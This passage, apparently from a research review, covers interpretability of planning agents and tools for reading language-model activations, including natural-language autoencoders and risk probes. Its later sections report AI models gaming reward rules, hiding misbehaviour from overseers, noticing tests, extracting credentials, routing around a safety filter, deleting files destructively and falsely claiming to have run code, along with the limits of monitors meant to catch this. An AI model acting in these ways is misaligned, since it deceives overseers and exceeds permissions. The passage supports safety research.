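|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
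| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the third layer, random edits changed the agent's route 27.8% of the time, with a standard deviation of 38 points between the five sets, but the trained directions worked far more often. A few steps after an edit, the arrows showing the decoded plan also followed the long route in the researchers' examples, as if the network had built a new plan around the altered squares.

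These levels were simple and made for the purpose. On difficult standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the agent's next action. Editing the box plan produced the chosen direction 49.3% of the time. Many failures came from directions that would have trapped the box, so the researchers also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked without trapping it. This happened 82.5% of the time with edits to the box plan, but only 20.7% of the time with edits to the plan for the agent's own path. If the researchers stopped editing after forcing a poor plan, the network usually replaced it with a better one.

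### How the network builds a route

The probes turned out to be partly responsible for the weak effect of the agent edits. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected the network's hidden state directly, without probes. The hidden state has 96 channels, 32 in each layer. Each channel holds one activation per square, so an observer can view the channel as a picture of the board. The researchers sorted the channels into groups by hand, then edited some of the groups to see how often they could make the agent take a different action of their choosing.

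| Group | Channels | Where or when the channels are active | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in one direction | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in one direction | 53.2% |
| Combined paths | 29 | Squares on paths in several directions | not given |
| Next action at the agent's square | 4 | The agent's square, for one direction each | 98.9% |
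| Next action across the board | 4 | Every square, for one direction each | 99.7% |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | not given |
| No label | 21 | No pattern the researchers could identify | not given |

The researchers call the first three groups path channels. Editing the next-action channels changes little more than the output, so the near-perfect scores there are weak evidence about planning. The scores for box and agent movement are more informative. They exceed the earlier probes' 82.5% and 20.7% because those probes also put weight on channels that predict movement without causing it. Agent-movement channels score lower than box-movement channels because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

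The researchers also removed what a channel had carried over from earlier steps, while still letting the network recompute it from an observation. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. When the groups were matched in size by using 37 randomly chosen path channels, the drop was still 41.3%. Most of the lasting plan is therefore in the path channels, though the others contribute something.

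The network extends routes through plan extension kernels, which are small grids of weights that determine how activations at one square affect those nearby. For example, suppose a corridor has five squares, with a box on the first and a target on the fifth. The network's input activates the "box right" channel at square 1, where the box is, and at square 4, from which one more push would put it on the target. A forward kernel extends the activation from square 1 to square 2, and a backward kernel extends it from square 4 to square 3. Together, the four active squares represent four pushes to the right. Other kernels extend a route around a corner, but their weights are smaller, so routes tend to go straight until something blocks them.

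Walls produce negative activations. The kernels that extend a route also pass these negative values back along it, so a route that runs into a wall fades from its blocked end and another can replace it. In one level, when the researchers forced the activations at a wall to be positive, the network drew its route straight through the wall. In tests on 512 levels, making a negative activation positive stopped the neighbouring part of the route from fading in 85% of cases for channels that represent distant moves and 49% for channels that represent near-future moves.

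If two routes take a box in different directions from the same square, the channels for those directions suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes, and the network normally settled on one within two steps. When they removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active. Channels for moves further in the future don't suppress each other in this way, so the network can store a plan to push one box right from a square now and another box down from the same square later.

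Four more networks trained from different random starting points showed similar channels, kernels and competition. But the account is incomplete. It doesn't explain how the agent decides to leave one box and continue with another. Moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes which plan it chooses, in ways that make no sense for solving the level. And 21 channels, more than a fifth of the total, still have no label.

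### Looking ahead in chess

The DRC is unusually easy to read because its hidden state is laid out like the board. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for something similar in a larger and very different network, the one used by the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally combines this network with a search through possible moves, but the researchers studied the network without the search. It is a transformer that treats the 64 squares of the board as tokens. It processes the board once and gives each legal move a probability, and it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess this way.

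The study used about 22,500 chess puzzles, each with a single best line of play. Leela's network solved all of them, but a smaller, weaker network didn't, so simple pattern recognition was less likely to be enough. In each puzzle, the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. If the network looks ahead, information about the third move should affect its choice of the first.

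For activation patching, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied activations from the altered board into a run on the original, one square at a time. Apart from the changed square and the destination of the first move, the destination of the third move stood out. In layer 10, replacing its activations reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. For the most influential of the remaining 61 squares, the average effect would lower it only to about 37%.

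Leela's network also has a component, called an attention head, that often moves information from the third move's destination square to the first's. The researchers describe this as moving information "backward in time". One number controls how much information flows between these two squares. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting that number to zero had an effect large enough to reduce a 50% probability of the correct move to 18% or less. Zeroing the head's 4,095 other connections together had a much smaller effect.

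The network also has heads that follow the way knights, bishops or rooks move. Blocking these heads from using the third move's destination often had a large effect too, but only when the heads matched the piece that would move there. So the network appears to compute what a piece could do from a square it hasn't yet reached. A probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

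These effects were weaker when the opponent's reply didn't capture on the square the player had just moved to. The puzzles were also selected to require look-ahead, so the results don't show how often Leela's network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the effect extends to the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh seems close to the limit. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two roughly equal lines of play. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, which is expected if the network compares the two lines.

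### Foraging for food and finishing a rhyme

In Sokoban and chess, the agent sees the whole board. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026), from the Kempner Institute at Harvard, studies agents that see only their immediate surroundings. The agents live on a 96 × 96 grid, where they have to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. Food grows back slowly in scattered patches, so an agent has to remember where it found some. If an agent dies, it starts again in a new world.

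The agents were ordinary recurrent networks with no world model. They explored in loops that returned to the starting point, then began to travel directly between known patches. They preferred recently visited patches that had provided a lot of food. A decoder trained on the hidden state could predict an agent's position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead.

This is weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban results. If an agent always walks to the best patch it remembers, its position 50 steps ahead is predictable even if it chooses only one step at a time. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that behaviour alone can hardly distinguish planning from such a simple rule. They consider the decoded positions a strong sign of planning, but they don't report changing the hidden state to see whether the agent goes somewhere else. They had also trained the agents to estimate their own current position,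 which may have made future positions easier to decode.

The clearest test for language models has been rhyme. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyming word before it writes the line that ends with it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers broke the model's activations into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one recognizable thing. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the second line began. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes the experiment and tests whether its results extend to other models.

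The team then suppressed these two features and added one for "green" at different positions in the text. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. In another test, they added a planned word to 25 poems, and the new line ended with that word in 70% of cases. The model also rewrote the rest of the line to lead up to it. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tools missed some of these features or the model doesn't always plan its rhymes.

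*What's the plan?* (2026) divides this kind of planning into two parts and reports evidence of both in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In forward planning, the model represents a later word before reaching it. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose the words in between.

Jacopin could not find a plan at the line break in four open-weight models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a rhyming word's feature had an effect, but almost always at the last token before the rhyme, where it may simply make the model say the word. When Jacopin strengthened a word at the line break and let the model write the whole line, that word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples and the rhyme stayed the same.

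Jacopin selected features that promote a particular word as output, but a model may not store a plan that way, so these might have been the wrong features. Jacopin therefore also replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a nearly identical poem that used another rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

The two papers cover some models of similar size but reach different conclusions, perhaps because their methods differ. Jacopin presents the negative result as a limit on where the Anthropic finding applies, and cites other work arguing that this kind of planning emerges as models get larger.

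### Could learned rules of thumb explain the results?

A network trained on enough positions might react to familiar patterns without considering the future. A chess network could learn what a knight attacking two pieces looks like and that such a move is usually good. A Sokoban network could learn which way boxes tend to go in certain arrangements. A probe could still decode the agent's future moves from such a network, because the patterns the agent reacts to also determine where it will end up.

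This is a good objection to decoding alone, but the interventions are harder to explain this way. If information about the third move were only a by-product, removing it shouldn't change the first move. If the arrows in Sokoban only described where the agent was heading, adding a direction to one square shouldn't send it along a new route.

The DRC can also solve levels much larger than those it trained on. It trained only on 10 × 10 grids, including the outer walls, but with a simpler output stage that accepts bigger boards, it solves a winding corridor on grids of up to 15 × 15. On larger grids it fails because activations fade as a route gets longer. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2, and the network then solved the corridor on grids of up to 25 × 25. In a different level, the same change worked on grids of up to 40 × 40. This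 success is hard to explain by memorized arrangements of boxes. The researchers got the idea for the change from their account of how routes grow.

It is less clear whether the DRC compares finished plans and chooses the best. Bush and colleagues think the network evaluates its plans, mainly because the decoded routes change when those routes run into problems. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several complete plans and pick the one with the highest predicted reward.

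Their later work suggests that the network mostly chooses the route that connects first. In one test, they started the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to complete. It chose the longer one, although every extra step reduces the reward. When the longer route had three squares left instead, it chose the shorter one. The network usually chooses short routes because they take less time to build, and it doesn't seem to count their steps.

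Planning and rules of thumb may therefore overlap. Each extension kernel is a simple local rule, but by applying these rules many times, the network builds a route, abandons it at a wall and starts another. This meets Bush and colleagues' definition of planning if passing a negative value back from a wall counts as evaluating a plan. The mechanism is less well understood in chess, where Cruz concedes that the evidence can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

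Even when a network looks ahead, its final choice may not follow the result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. Information about the third move still affected the probability of the correct first move, and a probe could decode the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved.

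Anyone who had found only this look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quieter move. Sandmann and colleagues found that its last layers increasingly favour safe play. When they steered the activations to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering made the network solve 519 it had previously failed, but fail 129 it had previously solved.

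## Translating a language model agent's activations into words

A probe can answer only the question a researcher trained it to answer, such as which way a box will move. Someone investigating a language model agent often doesn't know what to ask. If a coding agent deletes a file it should have kept, it may have misread the task, expected a reward for finishing, or taken the whole exercise for a test. Three tools turn activations into words:

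| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Where the words come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | The activations at one token | A few active features and their strengths | People or a language model label the features after training |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | An answer in ordinary language | Training on questions with known answers |
| Natural-language autoencoder | The activations at one token | A few short paragraphs | Training to describe activations well enough to rebuild them |

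### Labelled features and answered questions

A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations a as a long list of feature strengths f, then rebuilds them from that list:

f = φ(W a + b)

â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each feature has its own direction d, and φ is a function that helps keep most strengths at zero. Training adjusts the weights so that the rebuilt activations â stay close to the original activations a, with only a few features active at a time. For example, when an agent opens a password file, feature 512 might have a strength of 3.1, feature 9,040 might have 0.8, and nearly all the others would be zero.

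We need labels for the features to interpret these numbers. To label feature 512, a person or a language model reads the passages in which the feature was strongest and decides what they have in common. If most of them are about leaked passwords, the label might be "security risks". The label is a guess based on examples, and it may not fit what the feature responds to in a new situation.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an activation oracle as a lightly retrained copy of the language model under study. The researcher puts saved activations and a question, such as "Does the model think it is being tested?", into the oracle's prompt, and the oracle writes an answer. The researcher needs no labels to use the oracle, but training it requires questions with known answers. One training dataset uses conversations in which an instruction determines the answer,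 for example one to talk about quantum mechanics.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles on this dataset to read the activations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered the oracles' scores by about 10%. The oracles also gave confident but made-up answers. When asked about a reply on electronic locks, one gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. A question can also give away the answer, because an oracle asked whether the model thinks a user is Russian can simply guess yes.

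The researchers blame these faults partly on narrow training data. They also note that any method trained on known answers has to generalize to cases where nobody knows the answer. An oracle trained on conversations may therefore be less reliable when it reads an agent running commands and editing files.

### Training on rebuilt activations

A natural-language autoencoder learns without known answers. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, reads an activation and describes it in up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, sees only this description and tries to reproduce the original activation. One round of training goes as follows:

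1. The researchers run the model on some text and save its activations at a chosen layer.
2. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation.
3. The reconstructor turns each description back into a list of activations.
4. The training program measures the squared distance between each rebuilt list and the original.
5. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this distance, and makes the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions that led to the smallest distances.

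With z for a description and R(z) for the activations rebuilt from it, the verbalizer's reward is:

reward = −‖a − R(z)‖²

Take the agent searching for a key. If "expects the key in the left room" leads to a distance of 0.2 and "a story about a house" to 0.7, the rewards are −0.2 and −0.7, so training favours the first description. To score the whole system, researchers compare its average error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

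fraction of variance explained = 1 − error of the rebuilt activations / error of the average guess

If these errors are 0.15 and 0.50, the system explains 0.70 of the variance.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a raw activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a text. This raised the score to 0.3–0.4, and the training loop then raised it to 0.6–0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the summaries must have introduced biases they did not measure.

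### Why a false description can rebuild the activations

The reward does not depend on whether a description is true. The verbalizer could write "kitchen" whenever the agent expects the key on the left and "garden" whenever it expects the key on the right. The reconstructor would learn this code and rebuild the activations perfectly, but the descriptions would mislead a human reader.

The researchers discouraged such codes by penalizing the verbalizer for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. They also checked for codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well with the altered text, so most of the information it used seems to come from the words' ordinary meaning.

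The verbalizer could also get a good score by copying the text the model had just read. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a version that reads activations from 12 consecutive tokens. Its descriptions repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the original text on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for the full system. Much of a good score can therefore come from text the observer already has. The paper found no sign that the copying made the descriptions less useful in its other tests.

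False details can also persist because training penalizes the verbalizer little for them. In one description of a text about Korean history, the verbalizer named a royal chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims damaged the rebuilding more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. The share of false claims also stayed roughly the same as training continued, even though the rebuilding improved.

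Claims about the general subject were right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and distrust isolated details. But they could test these rules only on claims about the text, because they had no way to check claims about the model's beliefs. They also tested them on ordinary documents, which made up about 95% of the training text, so the error rate may differ for agents.

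### Explaining what an agent did

In one test, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. According to the verbalizer's descriptions, it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. The descriptions included words related to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the conflict but had not planned to deceive.

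They checked this account with a second method, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to the output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the answer more than a feature for the tool's 92. Like the household agent that overlooked the knife, Opus 4.6 discounted an observation, but it was right to distrust the tool's result.

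In another investigation, the descriptions led researchers to faulty training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the model switched to it, as if the model had decided that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers suspected the training data and found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

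Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a scoring rule that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description from the end of the scoring rule and changed "reward" to "penalty". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model along the difference between the two results. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did when steered in a random direction.

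This is evidence that the model's idea of what earns a reward affected its choice. It is weaker evidence that the original description was accurate, because the reconstructor might produce an effective steering direction from any sentence about penalties. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

### Awareness of being tested

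If a model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested, the test is weak evidence of how it will act in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer was about to have it replaced and that the engineer was having an affair. The model did not attempt blackmail, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But one of the verbalizer's descriptions of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

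To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had a language model grade their descriptions. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of its 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader 97% of the time.

Counting a transcript as aware when just one of its 50 descriptions is flagged makes false alarms more likely. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by chance, since 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. In real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, and both were conversations about designing tests.

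*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that awareness of being tested exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and less than 1% in ordinary conversations.

The method also missed some clear cases in the blackmail test, where the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the descriptions showed this suspicion. This is partly because 50 tokens cover only a small part of a long response, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement gave no sign of suspicion. The measured rates are therefore useful for comparing tests but do not show how confident the model was.

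To check the readings, the researchers compared tests with real use, rewrote test prompts to sound more realistic, and steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested. Measured awareness generally changed as expected, though several of the differences between original and rewritten prompts were small enough to be noise.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that these checks can't distinguish a belief about being tested from a representation of artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting. The objection is strongest for the rewritten prompts, because the rewriting removes the artificial style as well as the evidence of a test. Steering avoids part of this problem, because the researchers derived the direction from prompts that did or did not state that the model was being tested. But steering mainly shows that the verbalizer can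 report the idea after researchers have added it, and doesn't show that the model had formed the idea by itself.

### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

The same researchers tested whether the descriptions help an investigator find out why a model misbehaves. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to get high ratings from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Those other researchers first trained it on invented documents about a University of Oxford study listing 52 biases shared by all reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

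The investigator was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could question the target and use various tools. To succeed, it had to show that the target knew it was exploiting known biases of reward models; listing odd habits was not enough. Another Claude model graded the investigator's reports. The researchers had first adjusted the grader's instructions until it agreed with their grades for 22 of the reports.

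With a natural-language autoencoder, the investigator could succeed without seeing any of the target's training data, which was not reliably possible with earlier tools. The autoencoder also helped when the investigator could search all the training data. It did not help when the investigator could search only the documents from the first stage of training, because searching for "reward model" soon turned up the invented study.

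Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the test. Their features picked out particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive behind them. The natural-language autoencoder helped identify the motive but did not significantly increase the number of habits found.

Part of this success may have come from the verbalizer's own knowledge of the invented study rather than from reading activations. The verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained that knowledge, and the researchers think that training brought it out. This is useful for finding out what a model has learned, but it makes it harder to tell what the model was representing at a particular moment, because the verbalizer may report knowledge from its own weights. The choice of layer also mattered, since an autoencoder trained on a later layer named the habits but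 not the motive.

### What was active while an agent broke rules

Anthropic used both kinds of autoencoder to study Claude Mythos Preview's misbehaviour as an agent. It described this work in the model's 2026 system card, a report on the model's testing and risks. Most of the examples come from earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic believes the final version misbehaved less often and less severely.

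During training, Anthropic regularly searched samples of transcripts for features with labels such as "deception" or "reward hacking". It flagged a transcript if one of these features was stronger than in 99% of a comparison set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts and removed those where the model had only been reading or writing fiction about the subject, and people reviewed the most worrying groups. In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria that would decide its score.

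In another case, a user asked the model to submit a signed code change, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. It searched for them and eventually tried to extract them from a running program's memory. A feature for security risks became active when the model first inspected the program and grew stronger as the search continued. The verbalizer's descriptions also mentioned extracting secrets. Anthropic concluded that the model represented the action as risky, but found no clear evidence that it represented the action as wrong.

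In a third case, the tools seemed to give conflicting results. A safety filter stopped the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script. The model accepted the decision, then planned to have the user add the setting when starting the script. Features for secrecy, evasion and policy violations were active while it wrote this plan, but the verbalizer described the model as treating the workaround as legitimate. To reconcile the two, Anthropic suggested that the features represented getting around a check, without any judgment that this was wrong. The two results could both be right, but without the verbalizer, the features could easily have been taken as evidence that the model believed it was doing something wrong.

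Evidence from activations is stronger when the agent's words or actions support it. In one episode, Anthropic had told the model not to read the records containing the answer to its task, but the model's search was too broad and returned the answer anyway. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the leaked number and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion, writing that it should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

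### Steering destructive actions

To find out which activations influence such behaviour, Anthropic took transcripts in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or overwriting another developer's work. It cut each transcript just before the action and let an early version of Mythos Preview continue from there many times, with and without steering.

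Some of the steering directions were emotion vectors, which researchers obtain by comparing activations on stories about characters who feel different emotions. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or traits such as "perfectionist" or "cautious" had the opposite effect. Anthropic also found that in unsteered transcripts, positive emotion vectors were on average more active before destructive actions than before harmless alternatives.

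Steering also showed that a feature's label can be a poor guide to its effect. Steering towards a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" made the model search less for the missing credentials, because it more often recognized the danger and refused. Steering away from the feature also reduced the searching, because the model continued the task by ordinary means without considering a search. In some other cases, moderate steering towards such a feature increased the bad behaviour and stronger steering suppressed it. Anthropic suggests that these features represent both a forbidden action and its badness.

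*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts* (Peiris, 2026) questions whether the emotion vectors represent emotions. People use emotional language to describe situations, so a vector labelled "desperation" might represent having few options left. Elsewhere in the same system card, the desperation vector rose before the model cheated on a task and fell once the model found a shortcut. So one negative emotion seems to precede cheating, while others reduce destructive actions. Peiris argues that a representation of the model's situation would explain both results.

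The published results can't settle the matter because Anthropic did not report every tool's output for the same episodes. For the cases in which the model concealed its actions, Anthropic reported features and verbal descriptions but no emotion vectors. Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors in those cases too. If their activity doesn't change while the concealment features are active, a monitor based on emotion vectors would miss that kind of behaviour.

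### What changed in later system cards

Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos Preview was aware of being tested in simulated conversations and tasks. It left out any scenario that mentioned a test and read the verbalizer's descriptions at the token just before each response. About 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness, which the model usually didn't mention. Another 9.4% were ambiguous, and 83.0% showed no awareness.

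By September, Anthropic had handed much of this work to a Claude-based investigator. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes how the investigator read transcripts alongside descriptions from a natural-language autoencoder, looking for places where the descriptions differed from what the model had said or done. Claude grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them. In one pattern, the model acted as though the user had approved something they hadn't.

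In one example, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and claimed that one version won decisively "in my runs". According to the descriptions at those words, it had never run the simulation. This matches the log, which shows that the model had no tool for running code. In another example, the model spent months of simulated time supporting a dependent user, and the descriptions repeatedly called the conversation a graded exercise. That is harder to check, although much later the model briefly considered in its written reasoning whether the conversation was a role-play or a test.

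These readings came from an early version of the model and mostly from transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged. They can help explain known problems, but they don't show how common the patterns are.

The next system card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, did report rates. Anthropic released the model on November 9, 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator now reads each transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to a particular choice or action. Mythos 5.2 reached this score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

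The 43% can't be compared with the earlier 7.6%, which counted single turns and did not require the awareness to affect anything. According to cheema, the new figure does not show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The link between awareness and a choice is also a judge's interpretation of the readings. A more direct check would be to steer the model away from the idea that it is being tested and see whether it acts differently, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview.

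### Reading activations before a tool call

Natural-language autoencoders are too slow to use on every step an agent takes. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A probe needs only a few calculations, so it can run before the agent acts.

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, built two such probes for the open-weight models GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 27B. One estimates whether the next step requires a tool, and the other estimates whether the tool call is low, medium or high risk. For example, reading account data is low risk, while logging in or sending a message is high risk. They averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens before each decision, converted the result into sparse autoencoder features, and trained the probes on those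 features.

Their published counts make it possible to compare the probes with a rule that always gives the most common answer:

| Test | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool needed: probe | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Tool needed: always "yes" | 51.5% | 50.9% |
| Risk level: probe | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Risk level: always "low" | 88.8% | 86.7% |

The risk probe's accuracy is therefore high mostly because so many calls are low-risk. The probe is still useful because it identified 49 of 69 high-risk calls for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma, all of which the simple rule would have missed.

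Probes trained on the activations were more accurate than those trained on features. Tatsat and Shater still prefer features because a reviewer can see which ones caused a warning. How much this helps depends on the features' labels, which a language model wrote. For Gemma, the main risk features have sensible labels such as "usernames, passwords, authentication", but for GPT-OSS, one is labelled "motivation / overcoming challenges", which would not help a reviewer much. The main features for predicting whether a tool is needed mostly concern numbers and formal language, so that probe may partly be detecting the topic of a request.

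When the researchers removed the GPT-OSS probe's ten most important features, the probe changed its answer in 4 of 10 cases. Removing random features had almost no effect. This shows which features the probe uses, but the researchers didn't test whether removing them from the model would change the agent's decision to call a tool.

The first probe also doesn't predict what the agent will do, because it was trained to predict whether the correct next step was a tool call. In 760 test episodes, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three quarters of these failures. So the agent's activations may have contained the information that it needed a tool even when it didn't call one. But in the accuracy test above, the probe also gave false alarms in 23% of the steps that needed no tool.

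Finally, Tatsat and Shater applied the probes without retraining to the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a different set of tool-use tasks. The first probe was correct 87.7% of the time for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. However, their other results imply that about 88% of these steps needed a tool, so always predicting that a tool was needed would have been at least as accurate. Gemma itself almost always called a tool, even in 98.5% of the steps that didn't need one. Tatsat and Shater conclude that the probes' thresholds need recalibrating for each new set of tools.

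## Written reasoning as a record of the decision

Language model agents often write reasoning before each action, and this text is the easiest step-by-step record of a decision to obtain. An observer can read it as the model produces it, without training a probe or accessing the model's weights, and can give it to another language model to check. The text is also part of the agent's input, so it may help cause the next action, but it may also have no effect.

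### Three roles for the same words

Suppose the agent looking for a key writes, "The sensor read left twice, so the key is probably on the left", and then enters the left room. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) distinguishes three roles such a sentence could play. It could carry out computation that the action needs, because a transformer can do only a limited amount of computation per token and can do more by writing down intermediate results. It could be a note that the agent consults at later steps instead of going through the readings again. Or it could describe a choice that the model would have made anyway.

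The words are the same in all three cases. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the difference as two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the reasoning and one direct. A model can use both at once. To find out how much each contributes, researchers change the reasoning and check how the answer or action changes.

| Test | What the researcher does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
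| Truncation | Cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer at once | Whether the answer needs the missing part |
| Forced answers at successive points | Repeats the truncation after every sentence or paragraph | When an answer becomes available and when it stops changing |
| Filler | Replaces the reasoning with the same number of dots | Whether the content matters or only the extra tokens |
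| Corruption | Puts an error into one step and lets the model continue | Whether the error carries through to the answer |
| Resampling | Samples many continuations with and without a particular sentence | How much that sentence shifts the final answer |
| Swapping | Supplies reasoning written for a different situation | Whether the action follows the reasoning or the situation |

An agent can be interrupted at several points in its written reasoning and made to answer each time. Suppose it answers "left" before writing anything, "right" after its first and second sentences, and "left" after its third, fourth and fifth. "Left" was available from the start, but the commitment point, after which the preferred action no longer changes, came after the third sentence. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) measures both when the final answer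 first becomes available and when the model commits to it. It usually gives the model only 16 tokens to answer, and it discards replies that continue reasoning, since the model could have worked out those answers after its reasoning was interrupted.

A forced answer is what the model would say if it had to stop, which may differ from what it would have said if left alone. Token limits can also distort the results. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), reasoning appeared to reduce a model's errors on one problem because a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 31 runs before they reached an answer. The model gave wrong answers in 45–95% of runs under that limit, depending on the condition. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it gave wrong answers in 85–100% of runs, and the apparent benefit disappeared.

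Resampling interferes less because the model writes all the text itself, but sampling 100 continuations for each of 50 sentences takes 5,000 runs. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) judge that a thorough analysis of this kind would take too much compute for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### Keeping track of locked files

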